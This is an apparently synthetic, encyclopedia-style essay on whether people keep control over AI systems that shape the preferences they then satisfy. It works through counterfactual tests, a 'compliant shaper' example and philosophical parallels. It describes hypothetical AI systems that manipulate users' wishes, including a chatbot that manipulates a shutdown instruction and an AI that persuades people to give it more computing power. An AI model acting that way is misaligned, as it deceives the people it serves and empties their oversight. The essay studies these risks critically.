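# Human control when AI shapes the preferences it satisfies

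## What it means for people to control an outcome

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether people still determine what happens once AI systems plan, recommend, decide and act on their behalf. On one natural view, people are in control if things turn out as they want and would have turned out differently had they wanted something else. That view becomes doubtful when an AI system also shapes what people want, because the system can then make results match wishes by changing either the results or the wishes.

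### Command over a machine and control over the world

Most discussion of "losing control" of AI is about whether the people responsible for a system can instruct it, restrain it and switch it off. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that this misses much of what people care about, which is whether they can eat, find shelter, keep their friends and otherwise live as they choose. Being able to command a system does not guarantee these outcomes, just as a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

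A person can also get the right result without commanding it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models a chatbot that its makers trained to keep people talking. Under one of the policies in the paper, the chatbot first manipulates the user's instruction about whether to stop, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The user has no command over the chatbot, but it still shuts down whenever the user's underlying values call for it, because the policy depends on whether the user values the conversation. Whether this user is "in control" depends on whether control means commanding the chatbot or getting the result that fits one's values.

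Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states, any of which would do. Traveling faster than light doesn't test anyone's control, because it is physically impossible. Winning the lottery is possible, but no honest player can do it reliably. People want the sun to rise, and it reliably does, but they don't control it because it would rise anyway.

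Under this definition, control involves both setting a goal and getting it. Getting a goal requires repeatedly sensing the situation, deciding what to do and acting, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. A heating system too weak for a blizzard does not control the temperature of the room. Setting a goal means deciding what one wants, and it includes the freedom to reconsider. A job applicant who has been rejected enough times may send more applications, or may give up the search and retire early. Someone who could no longer change their goal in this way would have lost part of their control, even if every application now succeeded.

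Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it always belongs to a particular individual or group, such as a company, a government or a loose community. A delivery firm gets its parcels delivered without steering each van, by setting routes and offering bonuses to drivers who have their own aims. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court.

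*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power to get people to do what they otherwise would not. Legitimate power over others need not disempower them. For example, a basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a good life, for instance to obtain food and shelter or to form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether people exercised that influence through democratic votes or a single dictator did.

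Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement can occur separately. On the broad reading that Bales takes from earlier work, domination requires only that power over people exist, so people might live under it while getting everything they ask for. People could also be well fed and sociable in a civilisation whose direction no human affects. Control over outcomes bears most directly on incapacitation and disenfranchisement, in which people lose the ability to bring about what they want, in their own lives or together.

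### Matching what people want, and following it

Testing whether people control an outcome requires specifying what they want. A preference, or want, is a person's ranking of outcomes, which is distinct from their beliefs about the facts and the choices they make. Suppose a resident votes against a new park because she has heard, wrongly, that it will flood her street. Her vote is a choice based on a false belief. She may prefer a green town with dry houses, in which case the park might give her what she wants even though she voted against it.

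Suppose further that the town owns a disused railway yard and hands it to an AI planning system, which can build either a park or a road. Most residents want the park. (Combining many people's rankings into one is a hard problem of its own, and this example uses the majority's preference.) The system builds a park. Did the residents control what happened?

On the match test, they did: the outcome is the one they want. On the counterfactual test one must also know what the system would have done had the residents wanted the road. In symbols, let p stand for the residents' ranking, O(p) for the outcome that follows when they hold that ranking, and top(p) for the outcome it places first. If p₀ is the ranking they actually hold, then

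- the match test requires that O(p₀) = top(p₀);
- the counterfactual test requires that O(p) = top(p) for every ranking p in some range that includes p₀.

Three imaginary planning systems show the difference, given that the residents in fact want the park.

| Planning system | Result if residents want the park | Result if residents want the road | Match test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
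| Always builds a park | Park | Park | Pass | Fail |
| Builds what residents want | Park | Road | Pass | Pass |
| Always builds a road | Road | Road | Fail | Fail |

The first system is the reason to prefer the counterfactual test. Its designers may have chosen a park years earlier, for reasons unrelated to the town. The residents are lucky that the choice matches what they want, and if they changed their minds, it no longer would.

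The test depends on which rankings it covers. If it covers only the ranking that people actually hold, the two tests give the same result. If it covers every conceivable wish, no system could pass, since an inland town cannot have a seaport. The sensible range is presumably close to what Chin and colleagues call plausibly attainable goals, and "for every ranking" should then mean "reliably", with some tolerance for failure. The test is still imprecise, but it is precise enough to distinguish the first planning system from the second.

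Carey and Everitt make a similar distinction for commands. In their weak sense, a system is obedient if it never keeps running after a person requests shutdown. A system whose users never make the request meets that condition trivially. Their full definition requires that the system would shut down if someone directly set the request to "shut down", whatever the user was going to say.

### Two proposals of this kind

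The counterfactual test closely resembles an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments have demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, often without defining the phrase in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

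The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires that a belief would have been different if the facts had been different. For example, a viewer watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final leaves the room. Rain stops play, and the BBC starts showing last year's final, between the same two men. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he is this year's champion and switches off. Later the rain clears and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and based on good grounds, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

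Machines can be right by the same kind of luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies in every picture it was given, but did so by detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

Under the tracking condition, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would have reason to call off a strike because children are at the target, the whole arrangement of sensors, software and staff must be set up so that the presence of children would stop the strike. An arrangement that spares the children for some unrelated reason does not meet the condition.

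Tracing requires a system's designers to ensure that responsibility for any outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person need not be at the controls when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, if a pilot cannot override a faulty system, responsibility may lie with the pilot for skipping a check, or with engineers who did not properly understand what they had built.

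Tracking and the counterfactual test both require that the result would have been different if the relevant human reasons or preferences had been different. But in tracking, the result must follow a set of moral reasons, which is narrower than a ranking of outcomes. These reasons may belong to the machine's designers or to legislators, not only to its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons count, and which ones, is itself a moral judgement.

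Alex Turner, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a criterion in 2020 that comes nearer to ordinary wants. He called it non-obstruction, and Carey and Everitt treat it as a formalisation of human control. Take a set of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, let V_on(g) be how well the person can expect to do by the standards of g if they switch the AI on and then pursue g as best they can, and let V_off(g) be how well they can expect to do if they leave it off. The AI is non-obstructive for that set of goals if

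V_on(g) ≥ V_off(g) for every g in the set.

In the railway yard example, suppose that without the AI, the town has a 60% chance of getting the park built if it wants a park, and a 50% chance of getting the road built if it wants a road. A system that always builds a park raises the park's chance to 100% and cuts the road's to zero, so it obstructs one of the town's possible goals, even though the town happens to want a park. A system that raises the chances to 90% for the park and 80% for the road obstructs neither goal.

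The criterion is weaker than the counterfactual test in one respect, since the AI does not have to deliver what people want, only leave them no worse off than they would have been without it. A machine that did nothing would pass. So would a machine that caused a disaster in a world where an equal disaster was coming anyway, because the baseline is the "off" case, however bad that is. The result also depends on how capable the people are, since a society that can work around a badly designed AI loses less by switching it on. Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about the problem and did not suggest that anyone could calculate these values for the real world.

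### Why a thin standard appeals

People disagree about what a good future with advanced AI would contain, and they are unlikely to settle this before the systems arrive. A counterfactual test lets them postpone the question. The town can agree that the planning system should build whichever the residents want, parks or roads, without agreeing on which is better. Someone who thinks the residents want the wrong thing can still accept the test and keep trying to persuade them.

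A second reason applies even when only one person is involved. People do not know exactly what they want, and designers know even less about what those people want. A machine built to serve one precise goal does great harm if that goal is slightly wrong. If the machine instead keeps many goals within reach, people have room to correct the mistake.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system should promote human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without forming any view about which goals people actually have. To measure a person's power, they estimate the probability that the person would attain each possible goal if the person tried, discount it for delay, and combine the results on a logarithmic scale. A person who can secure any one of k different goals for certain has log₂ k bits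 of power, so two available goals give one bit. A single outcome that arrives regardless of what the person does gives zero bits, even if it is a delightful one. Their working hypothesis, which they have yet to test at scale, is that a system with this kind of objective would be useful as well as safe.

Such a standard guarantees little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider meaningful human control necessary for a good system but not sufficient, because a system under such control can still serve bad ends. The counterfactual test, too, is best understood as a minimum that any acceptable transition to a world with powerful AI should meet, whatever else people demand of it.

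Even as a minimum, though, this test assumes that preferences come from outside the system. To ask what would have happened if the residents had wanted a road, we imagine that preference, hold the planning system fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. Turner's comparison also starts from a goal that exists before the AI acts. It still counts some manipulation as obstruction, because a shopper who ends up with blue shoes no matter which shoes they liked beforehand has fared badly by most of the goals they might have started with. Heitzig and Potham's measure covers all possible goals at once, so it would not show that an AI had changed someone's goal.

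Some of these writers recognise this problem. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting their conditions for safe shutdown benefits its user, but point out that it might still influence the user's mood and preferences; it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Bales remarks that an AI which shaped human preferences and beliefs could steer civilisation in a way that falls outside his definition of disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, under which a decision counts as a person's own only if it does not come from something like brainwashing, indoctrination or subliminal persuasion. The counterfactual test has no such condition. It treats outcomes that follow people's preferences as evidence of control, which is sound only if those preferences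 do not come from the AI system under test.

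## The circularity objection, step by step

Suppose the town's planning system favours the road. It spends a year persuading residents that they need one, and most of them come to want it. The system then builds the road because they want it, and would have built a park if they had still wanted that instead. The outcome depended on what the residents wanted, but the system had picked the road before most of them wanted it.

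Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put the general difficulty briefly. If success means only satisfying the preferences people express, we "cannot distinguish" systems that respect human agency from systems that shape what people come to want. The full objection assumes that passing the counterfactual test is enough for control, and then derives a case that tells against the assumption:

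1. If the outcome would have fitted people's preferences whatever those preferences had been, people control the outcome.
2. An AI system can choose which preferences people have.
3. The same system can stand ready to satisfy whatever preferences people turn out to have.
4. So a system can choose people's preferences, satisfy them, and pass the counterfactual test.
5. A system that does this has settled the outcome itself.
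6. People do not control an outcome that an AI system has settled.
7. So an outcome can pass the counterfactual test without people controlling it, and premise 1 is false.

Human control is self-ratifying when the only evidence for it is preferences that the AI system itself produced. The evidence is circular because we use those preferences to find out whether people or the system decided.

The argument is only about whether the test is sufficient. The test may still stand as a minimum requirement.

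### The part of the causal chain that the test skips

Let P be the ranking that people hold when the system acts, and O the outcome. Let A be the outcome that the AI system favours, meaning the one that its training or instructions lead it to promote. Let U stand for everything else that shapes people's wants, such as upbringing, neighbours and experience. Then

P = f(A, U) and O = g(P).

The function f describes how people come to want things, and g describes how the system responds to what they want. Combining them gives O = g(f(A, U)), so what the system favours can affect the outcome through people's preferences.

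The counterfactual test varies P by setting it directly, so it ignores how people would have arrived at it. The result depends only on g, not on f. Any two systems with the same g therefore get the same verdict, even if one never influences anybody and the other determines every preference in the population. No refinement of g can fix this, because the difference between the two systems is in f.

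*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) makes a similar point with a diagram. In the usual picture of a safe AI system, arrows run from human evaluation to the system's behaviour. Human evaluation has "no parents", meaning that no arrows run into it, as if nothing in the world influenced people's judgements. The paper adds arrows to it from biology, society and the AI system, which turns the chain into a loop.

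Kanwal and Tran model the loop as a process in time. At each step, the next state of the world and the person's next preferences and beliefs depend on the AI system's actions and on the "interaction structure", which is how the product frames options and asks for input. Kanwal and Tran separate these two influences because the system's learned policy determines its actions, while designers and institutions determine the interaction structure. The aim that shapes people's preferences may therefore be a designer's or an institution's rather than the system's. If a shop's managers arrange its assistant's screens to promote one brand, the circularity objection still applies, but it is the managers who have determined the outcome.

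### Three systems and two futures

An imaginary island has 1,000 adults and an AI system that will plan how they live for the next fifty years. In future X, nearly everyone moves to a new harbour city, and in future Y, people stay in their villages. At first, 700 people want Y and 300 want X. The system favours X. This section compares three versions of the system.

The servant leaves people's wants alone and delivers whatever most of them want, so it keeps the villages. The rigid system will build the city whatever people want, and it campaigns until 600 people want it. The compliant shaper runs the same campaign with the same success, then holds a vote and delivers whichever future wins.

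| System | Number wanting X at first | Number wanting X at delivery | Outcome | Outcome if most people had wanted the other future at delivery | Match test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 300 | 300 | Y | X | Pass | Pass |
| Rigid system | 300 | 600 | X | X | Pass | Fail |
| Compliant shaper | 300 | 600 | X | Y | Pass | Pass |

All three pass the match test, since most islanders end up with the future they want. The rigid system fails the counterfactual test because a majority for the villages would still have got a city. The servant and the compliant shaper both pass, as they must, because they respond to the vote in exactly the same way. (Varying A instead of P would separate them, and a later section takes up that test.)

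An AI system can be able to shape preferences and still fail the test, so the objection would be too strong if it claimed that every such system passes trivially. The rigid system shapes preferences as effectively as the compliant shaper does, but it fails because it would not have complied.

Real readiness to comply also gives the islanders some protection. If the campaign has a 90% chance of winning a majority, they have a 10% chance of keeping the villages under the compliant shaper, whereas the rigid system gives them the city for certain. This protection shrinks as the system gets more persuasive, and disappears if the campaign is certain to succeed.

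Nobody could tell the rigid system from the compliant shaper by looking at the record, because in both cases the system campaigned, 600 people came to want the city, and the city was built. To tell them apart, an observer would have to inspect how the system works or wait for a campaign to fail.

The islanders' sense of being in charge would not help them either. Mitelut and colleagues review a neuroscience theory that the brain predicts the result of an action, compares the prediction with what happens, and produces a feeling of control when the two agree. That comparison, much like the match test, starts from an intention the person already has and gives no information about where that intention came from.

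### How well the premises hold up

Few writers would fully accept premise 1, that getting whatever one wants amounts to control. For Chin and colleagues, control includes setting goals as well as achieving them, and the counterfactual test covers only achieving them. They describe people whom a recommender system has radicalised. Such a person may still want a fair and peaceful society but now pursues lesser goals that no longer serve it. On their account, the person has lost control even if those lesser goals are achieved. This diagnosis depends on a mismatch between the person's larger and lesser goals. An AI that shaped preferences thoroughly enough would change the larger goals too, leaving no mismatch. To find a loss of control in that case, one would have to show that people had lost the ability to set goals at all.

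Premise 1 is easier to assume when the standard refers to intentions. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) frames the problem of control as the difficulty of getting highly capable systems to act reliably in accordance with human intentions and interests. The compliant shaper acts in accordance with the islanders' intentions at the time it builds, but it may still act against their interests. To say that it does, someone has to judge what is good for the islanders, and a thin standard was attractive because it avoided such judgements.

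Premise 2, that an AI system can choose people's preferences, is less extravagant than it sounds, because the system doesn't have to change most people's minds. To get a majority of 501 for the city, it must convert 201 of the 700 people who want the villages, or about 29% of them, and it doesn't need to know in advance which ones. It doesn't always need to change anyone's mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise it. A system like that could favour whatever people want today and prevent them from ever wanting anything else, and it would pass the counterfactual test throughout.

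Mitelut and colleagues tried to show how little influence an AI needs to change what a person chooses. In their simulation, a person chose repeatedly among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run, while the value the person put on each option drifted at random. With drift alone, the person kept using the different options over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI adviser that recommended the option it took to be most valuable to the person and slightly raised the value the person put on it. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random drift, yet the person increasingly chose a single option.

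A rough calculation suggests why such a small nudge can matter. If the pushes simply add up, 10,000 random ones partly cancel and typically total about 100 times the size of one. The same number of pushes in a constant direction, each 1/200 the size, total 50 times the size of one random push because they don't cancel. When the researchers restricted the adviser to the values the person held at the start, the narrowing was weaker but still occurred. A hard limit on how far the adviser could shift any option's value preserved more of the choices.

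This result gives premise 2 only partial support. The researchers put the nudge in by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that an AI system would learn to influence people. They argue that it would, because simpler human goals are easier to satisfy, but that argument is conceptual. The person in the simulation also lost options even though the adviser had no preference of its own. It strengthened whichever option it currently rated highest, so chance played a large part in which one won.

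Evidence from real platforms is indirect as well. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. A change in mood is not the same as a change in which future a person prefers. Still, premise 1 is a claim about every possible case, so one coherent counterexample refutes it. The evidence helps us estimate how often such cases will occur.

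Premise 3 requires the system to be ready to satisfy whatever people want, which is difficult if the islanders care how they reach a decision as well as what they decide. They might prefer a city they chose after arguing among themselves to the villages, but prefer the villages to a city they chose because of a campaign. If outcomes include how they come about, the compliant shaper frustrates these preferences.

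A reader raised a related objection in the comments on an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. The reader wrote that people value having several good options and choosing among them by their own reasoning, so an AI system that learned human values would learn to protect that. The summary's author replied that human values are quite flexible and that biology sets no hard limits on how far they can be eroded. If that is right, the shaper could remove the islanders' wish to decide for themselves along with their attachment to the villages, and would then satisfy every preference they had left. If it could not remove that wish, its campaign would leave them with an outcome they did not want. The circularity objection is therefore strongest against systems that can change people's wishes about their own wishes.

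Premises 5 and 6 concern what it means for a system to settle an outcome, and whether people can still control an outcome that a system settles. The compliant shaper's aim affected the outcome, since the islanders would have kept their villages if it had favoured villages. But the votes affected the outcome too, and two parties can both influence a result.

The islanders' control depends on how much they contribute independently of the system. If the campaign never fails, then once the system favours the city, the outcome is the city, whatever else is true of them. Their experience and their arguments with one another, all of which belong to U, no longer affect the outcome, and their preferences only pass on the system's choice. If the campaign sometimes fails, U still matters and the islanders keep some control. So premise 6 holds without qualification only when the system's influence is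 complete. When its influence is partial, the objection supports only the conclusion that people have less control the less the outcome depends on anything about them that the system did not produce.

One might also object that not every campaign takes control away. If the villages are going to flood and the system truthfully tells people so, it may have helped them choose well, even though it favoured the city all along. A later section covers whether such advice differs from manipulation.

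### Changing minds back before delivery

The compliant shaper campaigns once and then accepts the result. Suppose instead that it would campaign again whenever the islanders changed their minds. It will build on day 100 and needs 30 days to win back a lost majority. By day 50, most islanders want the city.

Suppose most of the islanders come to want the villages on day 60. If we hold that preference fixed until day 100, the system keeps the villages and passes the counterfactual test. If we instead let events run after day 60, the system campaigns again, most people want the city by day 90, and the system builds it, so it fails by the standard of what they wanted on day 60. If they changed their minds on day 80 instead, the system would not have time to change them back, and they would keep their villages.

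The verdict thus depends on how long we hold the altered preference fixed, which the phrase "if they had wanted something else" does not specify. If we hold it fixed until delivery, we test whether the system complies with wishes that exist when it acts. Letting it change before then tests whether a change of mind could have made any difference, which is closer to what Chin and colleagues mean by being able to reset a goal. This second test is stricter but harder to interpret, because a new wish may also fade when neighbours argue against it or the first enthusiasm wears off. To blame the system for the reversal, we would need to know what would have happened without it.

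In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) gives a well-known example of someone with this kind of hold over another person. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones will decide against the action (perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face that always precedes one choice and never the other), he intervenes with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Otherwise, he does nothing. As it happens, Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons.

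Frankfurt was attacking the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black played no part in what he did, so Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. Yet Frankfurt grants that what action Jones performs "is not up to him". John Martin Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), therefore takes the example to show that a person can be responsible for an action without having control over it. For the circularity objection, Frankfurt's concession about control matters more than his conclusion about responsibility.

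An AI system could put a whole population in Jones's position, depriving them of control over an outcome without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose the island's system had favoured the villages from the start, and would campaign only if a majority began to turn against them. No majority ever does, so the system delivers the villages without having influenced anyone, and its record looks exactly like the servant's. The islanders formed their preferences independently, so their control is not self-ratifying in the strict sense. But if the campaign would always have succeeded in time, they could never have had a city.

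Even when a campaign does take place, people can be responsible for their votes without controlling the outcome. Of the 600 people who end up wanting the city, 300 wanted it from the beginning. They resemble another of Frankfurt's characters, a man who has already decided to do something when someone threatens to punish him harshly if he doesn't. He would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision, and Frankfurt holds him fully responsible. The 300 can likewise be responsible for their own votes, even though the majority they helped form exists only because of the system.

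Critics of Frankfurt reply that Black does leave Jones a very small alternative, because Jones could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, describes this "flicker" of freedom and Frankfurt's answer that producing such a sign is not a morally significant action and does not come from deliberation. The islanders' flicker is larger, because they could really come to want the other future and keep wanting it for weeks. That may matter to how we judge them, but it gives them no control over what gets built if the system always has time to change their minds back.

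### "If he had chosen to"

Philosophers have had nearly the same argument about individual freedom. If everything a person does has earlier causes, it is hard to see how anyone could have acted differently. One long-standing answer is that "he could have done otherwise" means only that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this conditional analysis to David Hume in 1748 and credit G. E. Moore, among others, with developing it in 1912. It appeals because it makes the ability to do otherwise compatible with everything having a cause. Even if a murderer's beliefs and desires caused him to shoot, it can still be true that he would not have fired had he chosen not to.

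The conditional marks a real difference. A thief would have left the purse alone if he had chosen to, whereas someone with influenza would have caught it whatever he chose. The counterfactual test likewise distinguishes the compliant shaper from the rigid system.

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argues that the analysis nevertheless leaves something out. He compares these statements:

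- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.
- (c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

Suppose the murderer could not have chosen to hold his fire. Then (b) may still be true, because it is only about what would have happened if he had chosen to. But (a) is false, since he could not have done anything other than shoot. To get from (b) to (a) we also need (c).

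The counterfactual test, that the islanders would have kept the villages if they had wanted them, is (b) applied to a population. The compliant shaper makes this true, but if its campaign cannot fail, it also ensures that the islanders could not have gone on wanting the villages. Chisholm explains the gap using a question he attributes to the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, whether a man is free to do what he wills. Chisholm says that answering this question does not tell us whether the man is free to will what he does will.

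A defender of the conditional analysis could apply it again and read (c) as "he would have chosen otherwise if he had wanted to choose otherwise". The same doubt then arises about whether he could have wanted to choose otherwise. On the island, a system that can change people's preferences about the future may also be able to change which preferences they wish to have, so appealing to these higher-level wants does not necessarily put people's preferences beyond the system's influence.

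Chisholm's own position is too strong to support the circularity objection. He treats a man's beliefs and desires like the hypnotist who compels him. If they caused the act and he was not responsible for having them, he was not responsible for the act. Chisholm concludes that a responsible person must cause some events without being caused to do so, which makes each of us, when we act, "a prime mover unmoved". By that standard the servant's islanders may be no freer than the shaper's, because their attachment to the villages also had causes. Since all preferences have causes, anyone who thinks that the servant leaves people in control and the shaper does not has to explain what is different about a preference caused by the AI system that then satisfies it.

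## Earlier arguments about manufactured wants

Philosophers, economists and political theorists have long asked what, if anything, is wrong with a want created by whoever goes on to satisfy it. Their examples include an addictive drug, advertising, a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and politicians who follow opinion polls after months of trying to move them. Many of these arguments are about welfare, meaning how well someone's life goes, rather than control. Someone can be better off without having controlled anything, like a child whose parents pick a good school for her, or can control the outcome and be worse off, like a man who picks a dreadful holiday from a full catalogue.

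### A desire supplied every morning

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will never have to wait that long, because he gives you ample supplies. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of your days as you do now.

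Parfit aims the case at theories that measure how well a life goes by how far it fulfils the person's desires. Summative versions of these theories give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to its strength, and add them up. Suppose, for illustration, that the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 1 each day. With the drug, each day adds 10 − 1 = 9, so 10,000 days add 90,000. Without it, your fulfilled wish not to be an addict adds 1 a day, or 10,000 in all. By this arithmetic, the injection benefits you greatly. Parfit thinks that acquiring a series of strong desires and having them fulfilled is no benefit at all.

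Parfit rejects a proposal not to count desires that a person would prefer not to have, because it implies that agony is not bad for anyone. Someone in agony strongly wants not to be in that state, but would also prefer not to have that desire, since the state would not be painful if they didn't mind it. Under the proposal, their desire not to be in agony would therefore not count.

Parfit finds it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to stop. You took the morning desires into account when you formed these preferences, so the theory doesn't count them again. It therefore implies that the drug makes your life go worse, which is the answer Parfit wants.

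Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's addiction case works. He finds the notion of a global preference unclear, since this morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole. He also finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants something, knows it is happening and still wants it as it happens, but gets no pleasure from it. Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, seems to rule out such a person. But if the injections are pleasant and harmless, Parfit has done much the same thing as a friend who introduces you to a food that you come to crave and can always get. You would still wish you weren't addicted. Heathwood compares this wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing, and sees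 no reason for it to outweigh stronger desires that are fulfilled every day.

Heathwood's comparison is persuasive about welfare, but it doesn't settle who was in control. Suppose you had told your friend that you didn't want to start drinking coffee, and he slipped it into your cocoa until you craved it. You may enjoy every cup, and you would skip the coffee on any morning when you didn't want it, so your drinking passes the counterfactual test. But your friend decided that you would become a coffee drinker, and you can complain about that even if the coffee does you good.

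Global preferences also give less protection against a persuasive AI system than against the drug. Parfit relies on cases in which a person would globally prefer the same alternative "whichever way his actual life went". The drug case meets this condition because the drug doesn't change your opinion of addiction. But the islanders' view of how to live for the next fifty years is a global preference, and the compliant shaper's campaign changes it. Afterwards most islanders want the city even when they consider their lives as a whole.

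Asking people later whether they are glad would not help much. Parfit imagines a choice between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would regret neither. If having no regrets showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that we should compare the preferences he would have in each case, including their strength.

Heathwood tests this method with a stranger offer. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a new city, with new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. You can never go back, but a pill will gradually make you want all of it, and you will then get far more of what you want than you would have in your old life. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you. He would still turn it down, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational. If he is right, people can reasonably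 refuse a change in their wants that would benefit them, so the fact that the islanders are better off in the city would not show that the system was entitled to change their minds.

### Wants that production creates

In *The Affluent Society* (1998), first published in 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the idea of manufactured wants to attack judging a rich country by how much it produces. Economists accept that an extra loaf matters less to someone who already has plenty of bread, which suggests that production matters less as a country gets richer. Galbraith argues that economists avoided this conclusion by declining to compare a person's satisfactions at different times, and by treating any want, once it exists, as a reason to produce more.

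He asks us to imagine a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash on another. We would have every reason to applaud a search for the goods that relieve him. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and they worked harder the more he did to satisfy them, he might wonder whether the answer was "more goods or fewer demons".

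Galbraith thinks production creates wants in two ways. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers use advertising to create desire for what they make. He calls this the dependence effect, in which the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them. A country that produces more may therefore be no better off, because it also has more wants to satisfy. He compares an economist who ignores this to a charitable man who keeps collecting money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

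Galbraith accepts that a society can have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins. But he argues that nobody can justify a process by pointing to wants that the process itself created. The circularity objection to the counterfactual test has the same structure, with control in place of production. Galbraith also claims that contrived wants are not very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him to eat. This second claim, about how much the wants matter, doesn't follow from the circularity.

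Friedrich Hayek, an economist and a critic of socialism, attacked this step in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He thought that our innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. Nobody wanted novels, for example, before anyone had written one. If learned wants were unimportant, literature, music and painting would be worth very little. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and Hayek asked whether the pupils' taste was worthless because they owed it to their teachers.

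This is a good reply to the claim that contrived wants are not urgent, but a weaker one to the claim about circularity. Most people who defend teaching poetry would say that it enriches pupils' lives, not that it satisfies a craving for poetry that the lessons produce. A want can be worth satisfying even though its existence doesn't justify creating it.

Hayek's other reply concerns control over what people want. Galbraith says that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruits", which Hayek considers ambiguous. What people want does depend partly on what is for sale, but that doesn't mean a particular producer can decide what particular consumers will want, because other producers and many other influences also affect them. The consumer still chooses among competing offers. Hayek concedes that if a producer could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity".

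The reply thus depends heavily on there being many producers. Hayek briefly considers consumers who each face pressure from only one producer, and answers that other people's example would soon offset that pressure. But this depends on whether those other people face the same producer. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and each person's friends are a random sample of the town. If ten sellers each promote a different product to a different 100 people, about nine in ten of a person's friends will have heard a rival pitch. If one seller approaches all 1,000, every friend will have heard the same pitch, and their example may spread the seller's influence instead of offsetting it.

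A single supplier may still fail, because people's friends also have experiences and habits that the supplier did not produce. But competition no longer protects people, and imitation protects them only as far as these other influences survive. An AI system that advised a whole population and chose which of their neighbours' opinions they saw would be close to the case in which Hayek grants that Galbraith has a point. Having several AI systems would help only if they pushed in different directions, because a hundred assistants that all favoured the harbour city would leave the islanders in much the same position as one.

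Hayek's defence of learned wants holds even when there is only one supplier. If a monopoly publisher gives a town its taste for Jane Austen, the readers' pleasure is no less real, but the monopoly threatens their control over which tastes they acquire.

### Wanting only what one can have

People can also change their wants to fit their circumstances. Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) describes how someone who cannot get what he wants may try to become free by ceasing to want it. If a tyrant threatens him with the loss of his property, with prison, or with the exile or death of people he loves, he can escape the tyrant's hold by no longer caring about any of these. Berlin likens this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Giving up these wants may bring serenity or spiritual strength, but Berlin does not see how it can count as an increase in liberty.

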